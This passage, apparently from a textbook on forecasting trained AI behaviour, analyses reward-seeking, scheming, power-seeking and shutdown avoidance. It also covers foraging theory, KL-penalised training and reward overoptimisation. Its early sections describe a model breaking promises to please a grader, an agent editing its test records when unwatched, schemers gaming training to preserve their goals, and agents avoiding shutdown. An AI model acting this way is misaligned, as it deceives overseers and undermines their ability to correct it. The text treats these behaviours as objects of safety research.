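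In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether training strengthens this idea. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on different invented documents. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

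The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In separate coding tests, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of other authorities. The results changed little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, which makes it less likely that training simply made o3 more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

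The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a policy more sensitive to what it believes a grader rewards. It doesn't refute Turner's claim about what agents ultimately value, because the test can't distinguish a policy that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. Many forecasts don't depend on that distinction. Someone predicting whether the late version would keep its promise would have done far better by asking what it believed about the grader than what its developers wanted. Asking about those beliefs would have helped much less in predicting the early version.

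### Behavioural fitness and the motives behind it

The behavioural selection model, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in December 2025, replaces reward with a broader quantity. Behavioural fitness is how strongly the training process reinforces a pattern because of the behaviour it produces. The model places the pattern in a causal graph, where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. For the coding agent, the main path is:

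pattern inside the network → code it writes → tests passed → reward → reinforcement of the pattern → influence on behaviour in deployment → later consequences.

The code also affects what developers see in their evaluations, and so whether they deploy this version of the agent. A pattern is fit if, by any of these routes, its actions lead to its own influence in deployment.

We can use the graph to list the motives that could produce fit behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a sequel to the original essay, describes three main families of these motives. A fitness-seeker aims at influence in deployment or at something just before it in the graph, such as reward. A schemer aims at a later consequence, such as long-term power, and tries to do well in training because it needs influence to achieve it. A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, mostly for things earlier in the graph,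 such as passing tests, writing tidy code and pleasing the user.

When given the faulty test, the fitness-seeker adds the special case because it raises the score. The schemer adds it because a low score might lead training to change its goal. The kludge adds it because one of its motives is to make failing tests pass. All three submit the same code and get the same reward, so training on this test, or on more tests of the same sort, won't favour one over another.

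They can behave differently from one another after training. Suppose the deployed agent finds that it can edit the record of its own test results and has good reason to believe nobody will check. An agent that seeks a high score may edit the record. A kludge may carry on with the repair, because none of its motives involves the record. A schemer may leave the record alone because a false result gains it nothing in the long run, and instead look for a way to use the access later. Predictions of what the agent will do in this situation therefore depend on its motive.

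Behavioural fitness can also differ from reward during training. Many algorithms use clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of an action. Suppose one habit always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 20 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher average reward, at 2. If clipping gives any reward above 1 the same effect as a reward of 1, the second habit gets only a tenth as much reinforcement as the first. Real clipping is more complicated, but the example shows why a forecaster who knows only the reward function could predict the wrong habit.

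Fitness is useful only if we can work out what training will reinforce from the scoring, the algorithm and the developers' choices, before we look at the trained policy. Otherwise we risk fitting an objective to the behaviour afterwards, which is the kind of storytelling that Gould and Lewontin criticised.

Even then, several motives may be equally fit, so which one the agent learns depends on other influences, which Redwood Research calls "implicit priors". A single goal that applies everywhere might have an advantage over a kludge of motives, because training can reinforce it in more situations. Schemers share this advantage, but they also need a step of reasoning that connects good performance to their long-term goal. If training never requires the agent to act on the difference between performing well and pursuing that goal, the step might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. These are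 plausible guesses about what neural networks learn, but they don't follow from the causal graph.

Some people have tried to predict which goal training will produce by counting the possibilities. They argue that there are far more possible schemers than possible agents with the intended goal, because almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to perform well in training. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs could label 20 new pictures in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, and only one is entirely correct. If each way were equally likely, we would expect the network to do no better than chance, but trained networks often do very well on new pictures.

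The counting argument fails because training doesn't pick at random from every function that fits the data. We need a prior over networks, meaning an estimate of how readily this kind of training produces each kind of network. Without one, the number of possible schemers is not evidence that schemers are likely or unlikely, so someone who expects training to produce honest agents needs a prior too.

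Experiments can supply some of this information. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. We would not expect such a large change in other tasks if the training had only added a few narrow tricks for cheating, so this is some evidence that training on a particular exploit can strengthen a more general motive, at least in that model.

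The selection model leaves out the possibility that an agent changes its motives by reflecting on them. Its author later acknowledged this as a large omission and thought that reflection might even turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. A policy that pursues reward on its current task may have to decide what to do when it controls the reward process. Its training gives it little guidance about that, and it might settle on some longer-term goal instead. Agents that share memories could also pass such changes to one another. A calculation of fitness during training includes none of this, so the model is safer to apply to an agent that works briefly and then starts afresh than to one that deliberates for weeks.

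### Leaving the objective open

If we can't tell which goal a policy has, we might still find behaviour that suits most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves theorems of this kind for an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The theorems concern how often a given action is optimal as the reward function varies.

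Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to end state A, and the second lets it choose among end states B, C and D. The agent stays in its end state forever, so only that state's reward matters. We don't know the rewards, but we assume they are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each of the four states is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The second action is optimal if the best state is B, C or D, which has probability 3/4.

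If A is a shutdown, the agent avoids it for three-quarters of reward functions, even though the rewards are not biased against shutdown. With 99 alternatives instead of three, it would avoid shutdown for 99% of them. Turner and colleagues define power roughly as the best value an agent can attain from a state, averaged over reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 0.5 after the action that leads to A and 0.75 after the action that leads to the three alternatives. The second figure is the average of the highest of three such draws.

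The theorems do not require the rewards to be independent. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders, and the highest reward falls on A in 6 of them and on another state in 18. In general, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other.

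The result counts rearrangements, and developers don't choose a rearrangement at random, so the objection to counting motives applies here too. A developer who deliberately gives shutdown the highest reward has picked one of the 6 orders, and the other 18 don't make that agent any more likely to resist.

The theorems also concern optimal policies, which by definition make the best choice in every state, whatever the reward function. A learned policy may instead follow a fixed habit, like the one that kept splitting its effort 8 and 2 after the weight changed. Suppose training never offered the agent a choice like this one, and its habit is to take the first action on a list. Rearranging the rewards of the four states would then change the optimal action but not the habit. To apply the theorems to a trained policy, we need some reason to think that the policy has a goal and that its choices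 follow from that goal in new situations.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to fill this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They start with all the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, and that goals are equally likely if they differ only in how the same values are arranged over the states left out of training. The agent then enters a new situation in which it can accept or avoid shutdown.

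In our example, suppose training never visited A, B, C or D. The training rewards then don't restrict the values of these states, so a goal that fits the rewards will still fit after we rearrange its values over the four states. The earlier count therefore also applies to a learned goal, and the agent avoids the shutdown in A with probability 3/4.

Krakovna and Kramár's result depends heavily on its assumptions. They assume that the agent learns a goal and pursues it competently in the new situation, rather than acting on a collection of habits. The agent must also care enough about the distant future for its end state to dominate the decision. Finally, no state from training can be reachable from the new situation, so the agent must never have experienced the shutdown state during training.

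Developers can change this last assumption. Suppose they include shutdowns in training, and the agent consequently values A at 0.9, while B, C and D could each have any value between 0 and 1. The agent avoids the shutdown only if at least one of the three is worth more than 0.9. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, instead of 75%. But with 99 alternatives, the agent would almost certainly avoid the shutdown even at this value. The forecast therefore depends both on what the agent learned about shutdown and on how many attractive alternatives it has.

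The extension improves on reasoning from optimal policies alone because it identifies the assumptions about training that the argument needs. It doesn't show that those assumptions hold for any current system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise treat the case for power-seeking as dependent on the system and its constraints.

### Matching the objective to the forecast

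A forecaster can reasonably start with the training stage that most plausibly produced the behaviour in question. When several possible motives would lead to different actions, the forecaster should make a separate prediction for each motive and look for evidence that distinguishes them. The objective used can therefore differ between forecasts of the same policy.

| What the forecast concerns | Objective to start from | Evidence that would change the choice |
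|---|---|---|
| Which tasks a language model finds hard | Pre-training loss, given the network's limits | Accuracy and length of reasoning no longer vary with how common the answer is |
| Behaviour on tasks like those in reinforcement learning | Training reward | The behaviour came from fine-tuning examples, or persists after retraining with a different reward |
| Behaviour after oversight changes | Behavioural fitness, with a forecast for each likely motive | Changing the policy's beliefs about the grader has a large effect, or almost none |
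| Whether an agent with an unknown goal will keep its options open | None, but with a stated prior over goals | Training covered similar choices, or the agent's choices don't fit any stable goal |

The reward is enough to predict that the coding agent will write the special case for a faulty test, if it encountered such tests in training and tried this solution. Developers who plan to stop checking its work need to know more about its motives. They could start by changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did. If its code hardly changed, they would have less reason to treat it as a reward-seeker, although it might still have other unwanted motives.

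Redwood Research suggests another source of evidence, an "honest test". Developers truthfully offer the agent full control of its own training inside an isolated computer system, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that wants reward on the current task should accept, while one that mainly wants to influence what happens in deployment should decline, because accepting could lead the developers to withdraw it from use.

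The test works only if the agent believes the offer, and it becomes less informative if developers train against the failures it reveals. Such training might remove the agent's desire for reward, but it might instead teach the agent to distrust the offer or make it care more about staying in use. In any of these cases the agent would pass the next test, so developers who want to keep learning from the test have to leave some failures out of training.

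## A complete example: when a foraging agent should move on

Foraging is simple enough that we can follow one prediction from a model to a test on trained agents. An agent gathers food from a patch, more and more slowly as the patch runs down. It can travel to a fresh patch, but it gathers nothing on the way. The agent has to decide when to leave.

The biologist Eric Charnov solved this problem in 1976 with the marginal value theorem. The best policy is to leave a patch when the agent's rate of gain there falls to the best long-run average rate it can achieve, counting travel time. *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience*, a review, calls the theorem a cornerstone of optimal foraging theory. Biologists have compared its predictions with the behaviour of many animals, and AI researchers have since tested it on agents whose reward the researchers chose.

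### Deriving the rule

Suppose that all patches are alike. Let F(t) be the food an agent gathers by staying in a patch for time t, and let T be the travel time between patches. Each cycle of travelling and gathering takes T + t, so the long-run average rate is

R(t) = F(t) / (T + t).

This is the objective. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best stay, t*:

F′(t*) = F(t*) / (T + t*).

The left side is the agent's food intake rate when it leaves, and the right side is its average rate over the whole cycle. Staying a little longer raises the average while the current rate is above it, and lowers the average once the current rate falls below it.

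If the agent left as soon as a fresh patch would yield more than the current one, it would spend nearly all its time travelling, because the current patch yields less than a fresh one from the first bite onwards.

Now suppose the gain is 10√t, so the current rate is 5/√t. The condition becomes

5/√t = 10√t / (T + t),

which simplifies to T + t = 2t, or t = T. The best stay equals the travel time. If travel takes 4 units of time, the agent should stay for 4, and it gathers 20 units of food every 8 units of time, a rate of 2.5. If travel takes 9, it should stay for 9, and the rate falls to 30/18, or about 1.67.

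Longer travel leads to longer stays, and this doesn't depend on the square root. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues, 2013) derives a general condition for identical patches, which implies that the best stay rises with travel time if nothing else changes.

Their analysis also shows that foragers should not always stay longer when patches are richer, contrary to a common belief. If every patch in our example yields twice as much, the gain is 20√t and the average rate doubles, but the best stay still equals the travel time. If only half the patches improve and the travel time is 4, the agent should stay 6.4 in a rich patch, and its best stay in a poor patch drops from 4 to 1.6 even though that patch is unchanged. This is because the agent leaves both kinds of patch when their rate of gain falls to the same level, about 3.95.

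The peak is fairly flat, as it was in the effort example. With a travel time of 4, an agent that stays for 3 or 5 still gets a rate within about 1% of the maximum.

The theorem also relies on the agent visiting many patches. *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* (Dunning, 1988) lists this among the important assumptions of some models of patch choice. An agent with time for only one more patch faces a different problem, and should divide its remaining time between the current patch and the next.

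### What animals do

Biologists began testing these ideas in the 1970s. In *Hunting by expectation or optimal foraging* (1974), Krebs, Ryan and Charnov watched black-capped chickadees search a large aviary for pieces of mealworm hidden in artificial pine cones. Later studies of great tits, starlings and other animals provide good support for the prediction that animals stay longer in a patch when the next one is farther away.

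The theorem is worse at predicting exactly how long animals stay. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) surveyed 26 studies that compared observed stays with predicted ones. The animals missed the prediction in 23 of them, and in 19 the more common error was staying too long. Bluegill, for example, stayed between 4% and 157% too long on average. If the animals were just imprecise, they should have left too early about as often as too late, so Nonacs concluded that the model leaves out something fundamental.

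Nonacs suggested several things the theorem might leave out. An animal that has fed in a patch for a while without meeting a predator has some evidence that none is hiding there, and it gives up this relative safety by moving. Its hunger also matters, and it may be looking for mates or guarding territory while it feeds. When Nonacs simulated foragers that accounted for their energy reserves and the risk of predators, the best time for them to stay in a patch was consistently longer than the theorem predicts.

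No single one of these explanations fits all the evidence, though they may well be right for some species. *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* found that rats stayed too long when the delay between patches was short and left too early when it was long. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, only the humans overstayed, although the experimenters had warned them that trying to find every reward would hurt their results.

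### Training agents to forage

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, built a simulated version of Charnov's problem. The world was a flat square, 32 metres on each side, with two patches shaped like half-spheres. The agent started midway between them and had 3,600 steps to collect reward. A step inside a patch paid

r(n) = (1/30) · e^(−0.01n),

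where n is the number of steps the agent had spent in that patch since it was last in the other one. Each step therefore paid about 1% less than the step before. Steps outside the patches paid nothing, and entering one patch restored the other to its full value.

The patches darkened from white to black as they ran down, so an agent could see the current rate of reward. It couldn't see the average rate, which the theorem compares with the current one. It also had to learn to get from one patch to the other. It sensed the world through 24 simulated laser beams and controlled its own walking, turning and jumping.

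Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents for about 120 million steps each, using a model-free algorithm. The agents learned which actions led to more reward without first learning to predict how the world would change. The researchers set a new distance between the patches, from 5 to 12 metres, for each training episode, then tested each agent at 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres.

On average, the agents left a patch after 121.7 steps, when its reward had fallen to about 30% of the starting level, and then travelled for 57.7 steps. They stayed about 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between the patches. The theorem correctly predicted that they would stay longer when patches were farther apart, even though the agents had not been given the theorem.

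The agents nevertheless stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than was optimal under the theorem (standard error 2.7). This probably understates the overstay slightly, because Wispinski and colleagues calculated each agent's best leaving time from the average reward it actually earned, not from the best average it could have earned. An agent that overstays lowers its own average, which makes its calculated best leaving time later. In our example with a travel time of 4, an agent that stays for 9 units of time averages about 2.31. The patch falls to that rate after 4.7 units, so this method gives an overstay of 4.3, when the true figure is 5.

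### Counting the agents' impatience

The theorem assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward, but these agents were trained, like many in reinforcement learning, with discounting, which gives a reward less weight the later it arrives. Leaving a patch means giving up some reward now for more reward after a journey, so an agent that discounts future rewards should stay longer than the theorem predicts.

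We can work out how much longer. Let δ be the discount rate, so that a reward arriving after a delay s counts for e^(−δs) of its full value. Let V be the value of arriving at a fresh patch, and G(t) the discounted value of the food from one visit. If the agent stays for t every time, then

V = G(t) + e^(−δ(t + T)) · V.

The second term is there because the agent will be at another fresh patch after a time t + T. The stay that makes V as large as possible satisfies

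F′(t) = δ · e^(−δT) · V.

The right side is what the agent loses by delaying the next patch for a moment. As δ approaches zero, this loss approaches the long-run average rate, and the condition reduces to Charnov's rule.

With the same gain of 10√t and travel time of 4, a discount rate δ of 0.1 raises the best stay from 4 to about 5.3. At this rate, a reward one unit of time away counts for about 90% of its full value. An observer who ignored discounting would conclude that the agent stays a third too long, although its stay is optimal for its discounted objective. The longer stay lowers the long-run average gain per unit of time by only about 1%.

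Wispinski and colleagues made the same correction by simulation. For each level of depletion, they compared leaving at once with taking one more step of reward and then leaving, adding up discounted reward over the next 5,000 steps. Their corrected prediction was the length of stay at which the two choices were worth the same. The average gap between the agents' stays and this prediction was 0.9 steps, with a standard error of 2.8.

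This is a close fit, though it doesn't show that the agents were optimal. With only 12 agents, the result is compatible with an average error anywhere from about 5 steps too few to 7 too many. Errors at different distances also cancel out in the average. The agents still stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart, and left too early when they were 12 metres apart. Much like the rats, they stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, but not by enough.

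The correction also takes the agents' travel time as given. An agent that wandered between patches could still leave each one at the right time for its longer trips. The test therefore measures the decision to leave and is only weak evidence of whether the agents foraged well overall.

The fit doesn't mean that the agents calculated anything like V. Wispinski and colleagues looked inside the network and found units whose activity rose during a visit, and rose faster on visits that ended early. Recordings from the brains of foraging monkeys show a similar pattern. An agent could come close to the optimum simply by leaving when such a signal reaches a threshold. Wispinski and colleagues caution that the pattern doesn't prove that the agents, or the monkeys, decide this way.

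### What a world model changed

A world model is a part of an agent that learns to predict what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a world model brings an agent's behaviour closer to the theorem's predictions. The test was a two-dimensional game with two patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, in which the reward again fell by about 1% per step. The paper's formula gives a best stay of about 24 steps at the shortest distance and about 40 at the longest.

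Three agents trained for 1.5 million steps each. DreamerV2 learns a world model and improves its policy by training on sequences of events that the model generates. PPO and R2D2 are model-free. R2D2 never learned the task, so the comparison was between DreamerV2 and PPO.

DreamerV2's stays were close to the theorem's predictions on average, although it tended to stay too long at at least three of the four distances. PPO's stays didn't match the predictions at any of the four. On average, it stayed longest at the distance where the theorem predicts the shortest stay, so even the prediction that stays lengthen with distance failed. PPO also meandered between patches, while DreamerV2 mostly took direct routes.

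Fonseca and colleagues conclude that efficient decisions about when to leave come from the ability to anticipate, not from reward maximisation alone. Their experiment is too small to show this. DreamerV2 and PPO differ in many ways besides the world model, and Fonseca and colleagues tuned neither algorithm's settings. PPO's score was also still rising during training. Wispinski and colleagues trained agents with no explicit world model, yet these agents adjusted how long they stayed to the distance between patches and came close to the discounted optimum on average. These agents trained for about 80 times as many steps, though in a different and more complicated environment.

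Both experiments are consistent with a more modest claim, that a world model helps an agent learn to forage well from less experience. If so, knowing whether an agent has a world model is more useful for predicting its behaviour after brief training than after long training.

Wispinski and colleagues tested their agents only at distances within the range used in training, and Fonseca and colleagues reused the four training maps. So we don't know whether any of these agents would stay in a patch for the right amount of time if the next patch were three times as far away as any it had seen.

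### When a repair is legitimate

Adding discounting turned a clearly wrong prediction into one that fits closely on average. Gould and Lewontin complained that modellers can rescue almost any prediction if they may add whatever they like, so we need a reason to trust this repair more.

The best reason is that Wispinski and colleagues set the discount rates before training began, so they could not choose values to match the agents' stays. The correction might easily have been much too small or much too large. It also implied that agents trained to be more patient should follow Charnov's original rule more closely. The four groups of agents had different discount rates, and the more patient ones did tend to follow it more closely. In this case the original model had used the wrong objective, and anyone could have seen this from the training settings without watching the agents.

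Suppose instead that we don't know the discount rate. We see an agent stay for 5.3 when the travel time is 4, and infer a discount rate of 0.1 because that value makes the model fit perfectly. We could have matched any other overstay by picking a different rate, so the fit is no evidence that the agent discounts at all.

A fitted discount rate can still be useful if we use it to predict something else. With a rate of 0.1 and a travel time of 9, the best stay is about 18.9, more than double the undiscounted figure. An agent with a habit of staying a third too long would stay for only 12. If we change the travel time to 9 and the agent stays for 12, discounting was the wrong explanation, however well it fitted the first observation. We have to keep the rate at 0.1 for this test, because if we chose a new rate for each travel time, we would be fitting the observations instead of predicting them.

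People in laboratory foraging tasks tend to stay in a patch longer than the undiscounted theorem predicts, and Wispinski and colleagues recount that researchers have reduced the discrepancy by allowing for either discounting or attitudes to risk. If both changes improve the fit, we can't tell from the improvement which is right. People who gather mushrooms in the wild leave patches at about the times the undiscounted theorem predicts, so a discount rate inferred in the laboratory would have predicted their behaviour less accurately than no discounting.

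Knowing the discount rate also limits how much overstaying we can attribute to discounting. DreamerV2 valued a reward one step away at 99.5% of its full value. Applying the same correction to that game lengthens the best stay by less than two steps at every distance. Any overstaying beyond that would need another explanation. Fonseca and colleagues mention the agent's partial view of its surroundings and the randomness in its choice of actions.

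The agents in the 2022 experiment also need a further explanation, because they responded too weakly to distance even when discounting is taken into account. There is evidence against poor vision as the explanation. The agents' laser beams covered only a quarter of a circle, which could have kept them from telling how distant the other patch was, but Wispinski and colleagues also trained agents with beams pointing in every direction and report that the difference had no substantial effect on behaviour.

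Another possibility is that training on a mixture of distances pushed the agents towards a compromise, so they stayed too long when patches were near and too briefly when patches were far. If so, agents trained at a single distance should not make the same error when tested at that distance. An experimenter could check this by training a few more agents.

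## Limits on capacity, computation and departure from the starting model

Travel time was an external limit on the foraging agents. A trained policy is also limited by how much its network can store and how much computation it can do before it answers, and its training may penalise it for departing from the starting model. Changing any of these limits can change which policy is optimal, even if the reward stays the same.

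### The price of departing from the starting model

Developers who train a language model on a reward often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the movement by the KL divergence, which for a single prompt is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π₀ is the starting model and the sum runs over all responses y. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and large if the policy often gives responses that the starting model rarely gave. The objective becomes

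E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

so β is the price, in reward, of one unit of divergence.

We can guess the best policy and then check it. Multiply each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

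The policy has no effect on β · log Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*.

Suppose a model can give a flattering answer or an honest one. The flattering answer has a starting probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and the honest one has a reward of 0. At β = 1, the flattering answer's probability rises to 0.23. At β = 0.5 it is 0.45, and at β = 0.1 it is above 0.999. The rewards are the same in all three cases, so we need to know β to predict how often the model flatters.

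Developers could instead cap the divergence, and β would then be the shadow price of the cap. The policy with a share of 0.45 has a divergence of 0.41. Raising the cap from 0.41 to 0.42 would raise the best attainable reward by about 0.005, or 0.5 per unit of divergence.

The formula also implies that the starting model's influence never fully disappears. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(1/β), whatever the starting odds. At β = 0.5, a model that starts with a flattery rate of 0.1 reaches 0.45, and one that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.76. Even at β = 0.1, an answer with a starting probability of one in a million reaches only about 2%, and an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero.

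Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, found a lasting influence of this kind. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Instruct, on each of two feedback datasets with each of two training methods. At intervals they asked the models what a speaker would say about, for example, a disappointing cake, and estimated how much weight the answers gave to being informative and to being kind. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The feedback data moved the weights in the expected directions, but Qwen gave more weight than Llama did to being informative under every combination of dataset and method. Only one of the estimated quantities converged, and only under one of the methods. This fits the formula but is not a close test of it, because each model went through the feedback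 data just once and longer training might have brought the two models together.

The formula gives the best of all possible distributions, and training may stop well short of it. In Huang and colleagues' worst case, for example, the probability of the best response fell almost to zero before recovering. The KL divergence is also a crude measure of change. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) notes that it ignores how near one action is to another. Replacing a usual answer with a rare paraphrase can increase the divergence as much as replacing it with an equally rare falsehood.

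A real model can give many flattering answers and many honest ones, with different rewards. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's answers that agree with a user's mistake, and m₀ the same average over answers that correct it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

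When β is large, training favours the kind of answer with the higher average reward, but when β is small, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse this. Suppose that every correcting answer scores 0.5, while a tenth of the agreeing answers score 1 and the rest score 0.4, for an average of 0.46. If agreement starts at 10%, it falls to 9.8% at β = 1 but rises to 63% at β = 0.1. Developers who saw agreement fall slightly under a strong penalty could easily conclude, wrongly, that weakening the penalty was safe.

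### The same formula in economics

Economists had already derived a very similar formula for people with a limited capacity to process information. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) recounts that Christopher Sims started from this limit and set out his theory of rational inattention in 2003. In this theory, the agent maximises expected utility minus a penalty, λ, for each unit of information about the world that its choice depends on.

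Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay applied the theory in 2015 to choices from a finite list. In their solution, an agent chooses option i with probability

P(i | state) = P(i) · e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P(j) · e^(v_j/λ),

where v_i is the option's value in the current state of the world and P(i) is how often the agent chooses it across all states. This is the formula for the penalised policy with λ in place of β and P(i) in place of the starting model.

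Training takes the starting model as given, whereas the inattentive agent's P(i) is part of its solution. Suppose a commuter has two routes, and the usual one is faster on nine days out of ten. Taking the faster route is worth 1 and the slower one 0, and each unit of information carries a penalty of 0.5. The commuter's best plan is to take the usual route every day without checking the traffic, for an average value of 0.9. Checking is worthwhile only if the penalty is below about 0.46.

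Suppose a trained policy makes the same choice, with a starting probability of 0.1 for the other route and β = 0.5. Its objective penalises only departure from its starting model, so it can observe the traffic without penalty. On days when the other route is faster, it therefore takes that route with probability 0.45, by the same calculation as for flattery. The commuter would never take it. A forecaster who applies rational inattention to a policy needs to know whether the objective penalises the agent for learning about its situation or for changing its behaviour.

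### Choosing the best of several responses

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. Best-of-n selection samples n responses to a prompt from the starting model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

We can work out how far this moves the output from the starting model. Let u be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. If ties never occur, selection multiplies the response's probability by n · u^(n−1), so the very best response becomes n times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the selected responses. Since log u averages −1/n among them, the divergence is

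log n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties make the divergence smaller, so the formula gives an upper bound. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) credits this bound to Beirami et al. and Mroueh. The bound is 0.64 for 4 responses, 1.84 for 16 and 5.0 for 405.

In the flattery example, best-of-n returns the honest answer only if all n responses are honest. The flattering answer's share is therefore 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 34% for 4 responses and 81% for 16. These figures would be the same if the flattering answer's reward were 0.01 instead of 1, because selection uses only the order of the scores. Under a KL penalty, such a small reward would hardly change the policy unless β were also very small.

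Shapira and colleagues used best-of-n to test whether rewards predict if flattery will rise or fall. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they applied best-of-n, agreement rose with the number of responses on these prompts and fell on the others.

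Much of this is close to arithmetic, since a reward model that favours agreement will tend to select it. More informatively, Shapira and colleagues found that the gap in scores measured on one model's answers predicted the direction of change in a different model's answers. They did not test the formula's prediction of the size of the change, which would be a harder test.

### When more optimisation lowers the gold reward

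The reward model is only a proxy, and optimising it too hard can make the responses worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in 2022, using a fixed gold reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold reward at first rose roughly as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, then declined as the divergence grew. This happens under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

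Three kinds of response are enough to reproduce the curve. Suppose 79% of the starting model's responses are mediocre and score 0 on both the proxy and gold rewards, and 20% are good and score 1 on both. The remaining 1% exploit a flaw in the proxy, like the invented details in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and score 3 on the proxy reward and −1 on the gold reward.

The average gold reward starts at 0.19. Under a KL penalty it peaks at about 0.25, when β is near 1.5. At β = 0.5 it is −0.41, although the average proxy reward has risen from 0.23 to 2.15. Best-of-n peaks much higher, at a gold reward of 0.72 with 11 responses, because it is unaffected by how far the flawed responses outscore the good ones. With 100 responses, however, at least one is usually flawed, and the gold reward is −0.27.

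How far a policy diverges from its starting model is not enough to predict how much harm optimisation will do. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes with an objective that did not refer to the starting model. The middle-sized model overoptimised severely, while the smaller and larger models reached similar divergences without immediately collapsing.

A high proxy reward doesn't guarantee good responses either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses. Each model's scores for its own selections kept rising as the number of responses increased. The standard reward model gave its selections the highest scores of the three, but the gold model ranked those selections lowest.

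Aouad and colleagues asked how far optimisation can usefully go if the proxy comes from a limited number of comparisons, in each of which a judge says which of two responses is better. In their theoretical model, gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K can gain at most σ√(2K), however much it knows about the rewards. A policy that has learned from M comparisons can gain at most about σ√(2 log M), however far it moves. The attainable gain therefore grows roughly as

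√min(log M, K).

Increasing the budget K helps only until K reaches about log M. Doubling this limit requires squaring M, the number of comparisons, for instance from a thousand to a million.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained much smaller proxies on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n achieved with each proxy, trying up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest type of proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy can't distinguish the theory from a slightly different law. When the comparisons were free of noise, the evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies.

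The theory explains why the gains stop but not why the gold reward later falls. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward from the available comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the gold reward on average. Anyone who forecasts a decline therefore needs to explain how the actual proxy is worse than this estimate. In our example, the gold reward fell because the proxy gave its highest scores to the flawed responses.

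### Capacity and the preference for simple solutions

A policy's network also limits what it can learn. Modellers can rarely write this limit down as neatly as a KL penalty, but researchers have come close in small experiments on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without changing its parameters. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) predicted which strategy a network would learn and how that strategy would change during training.

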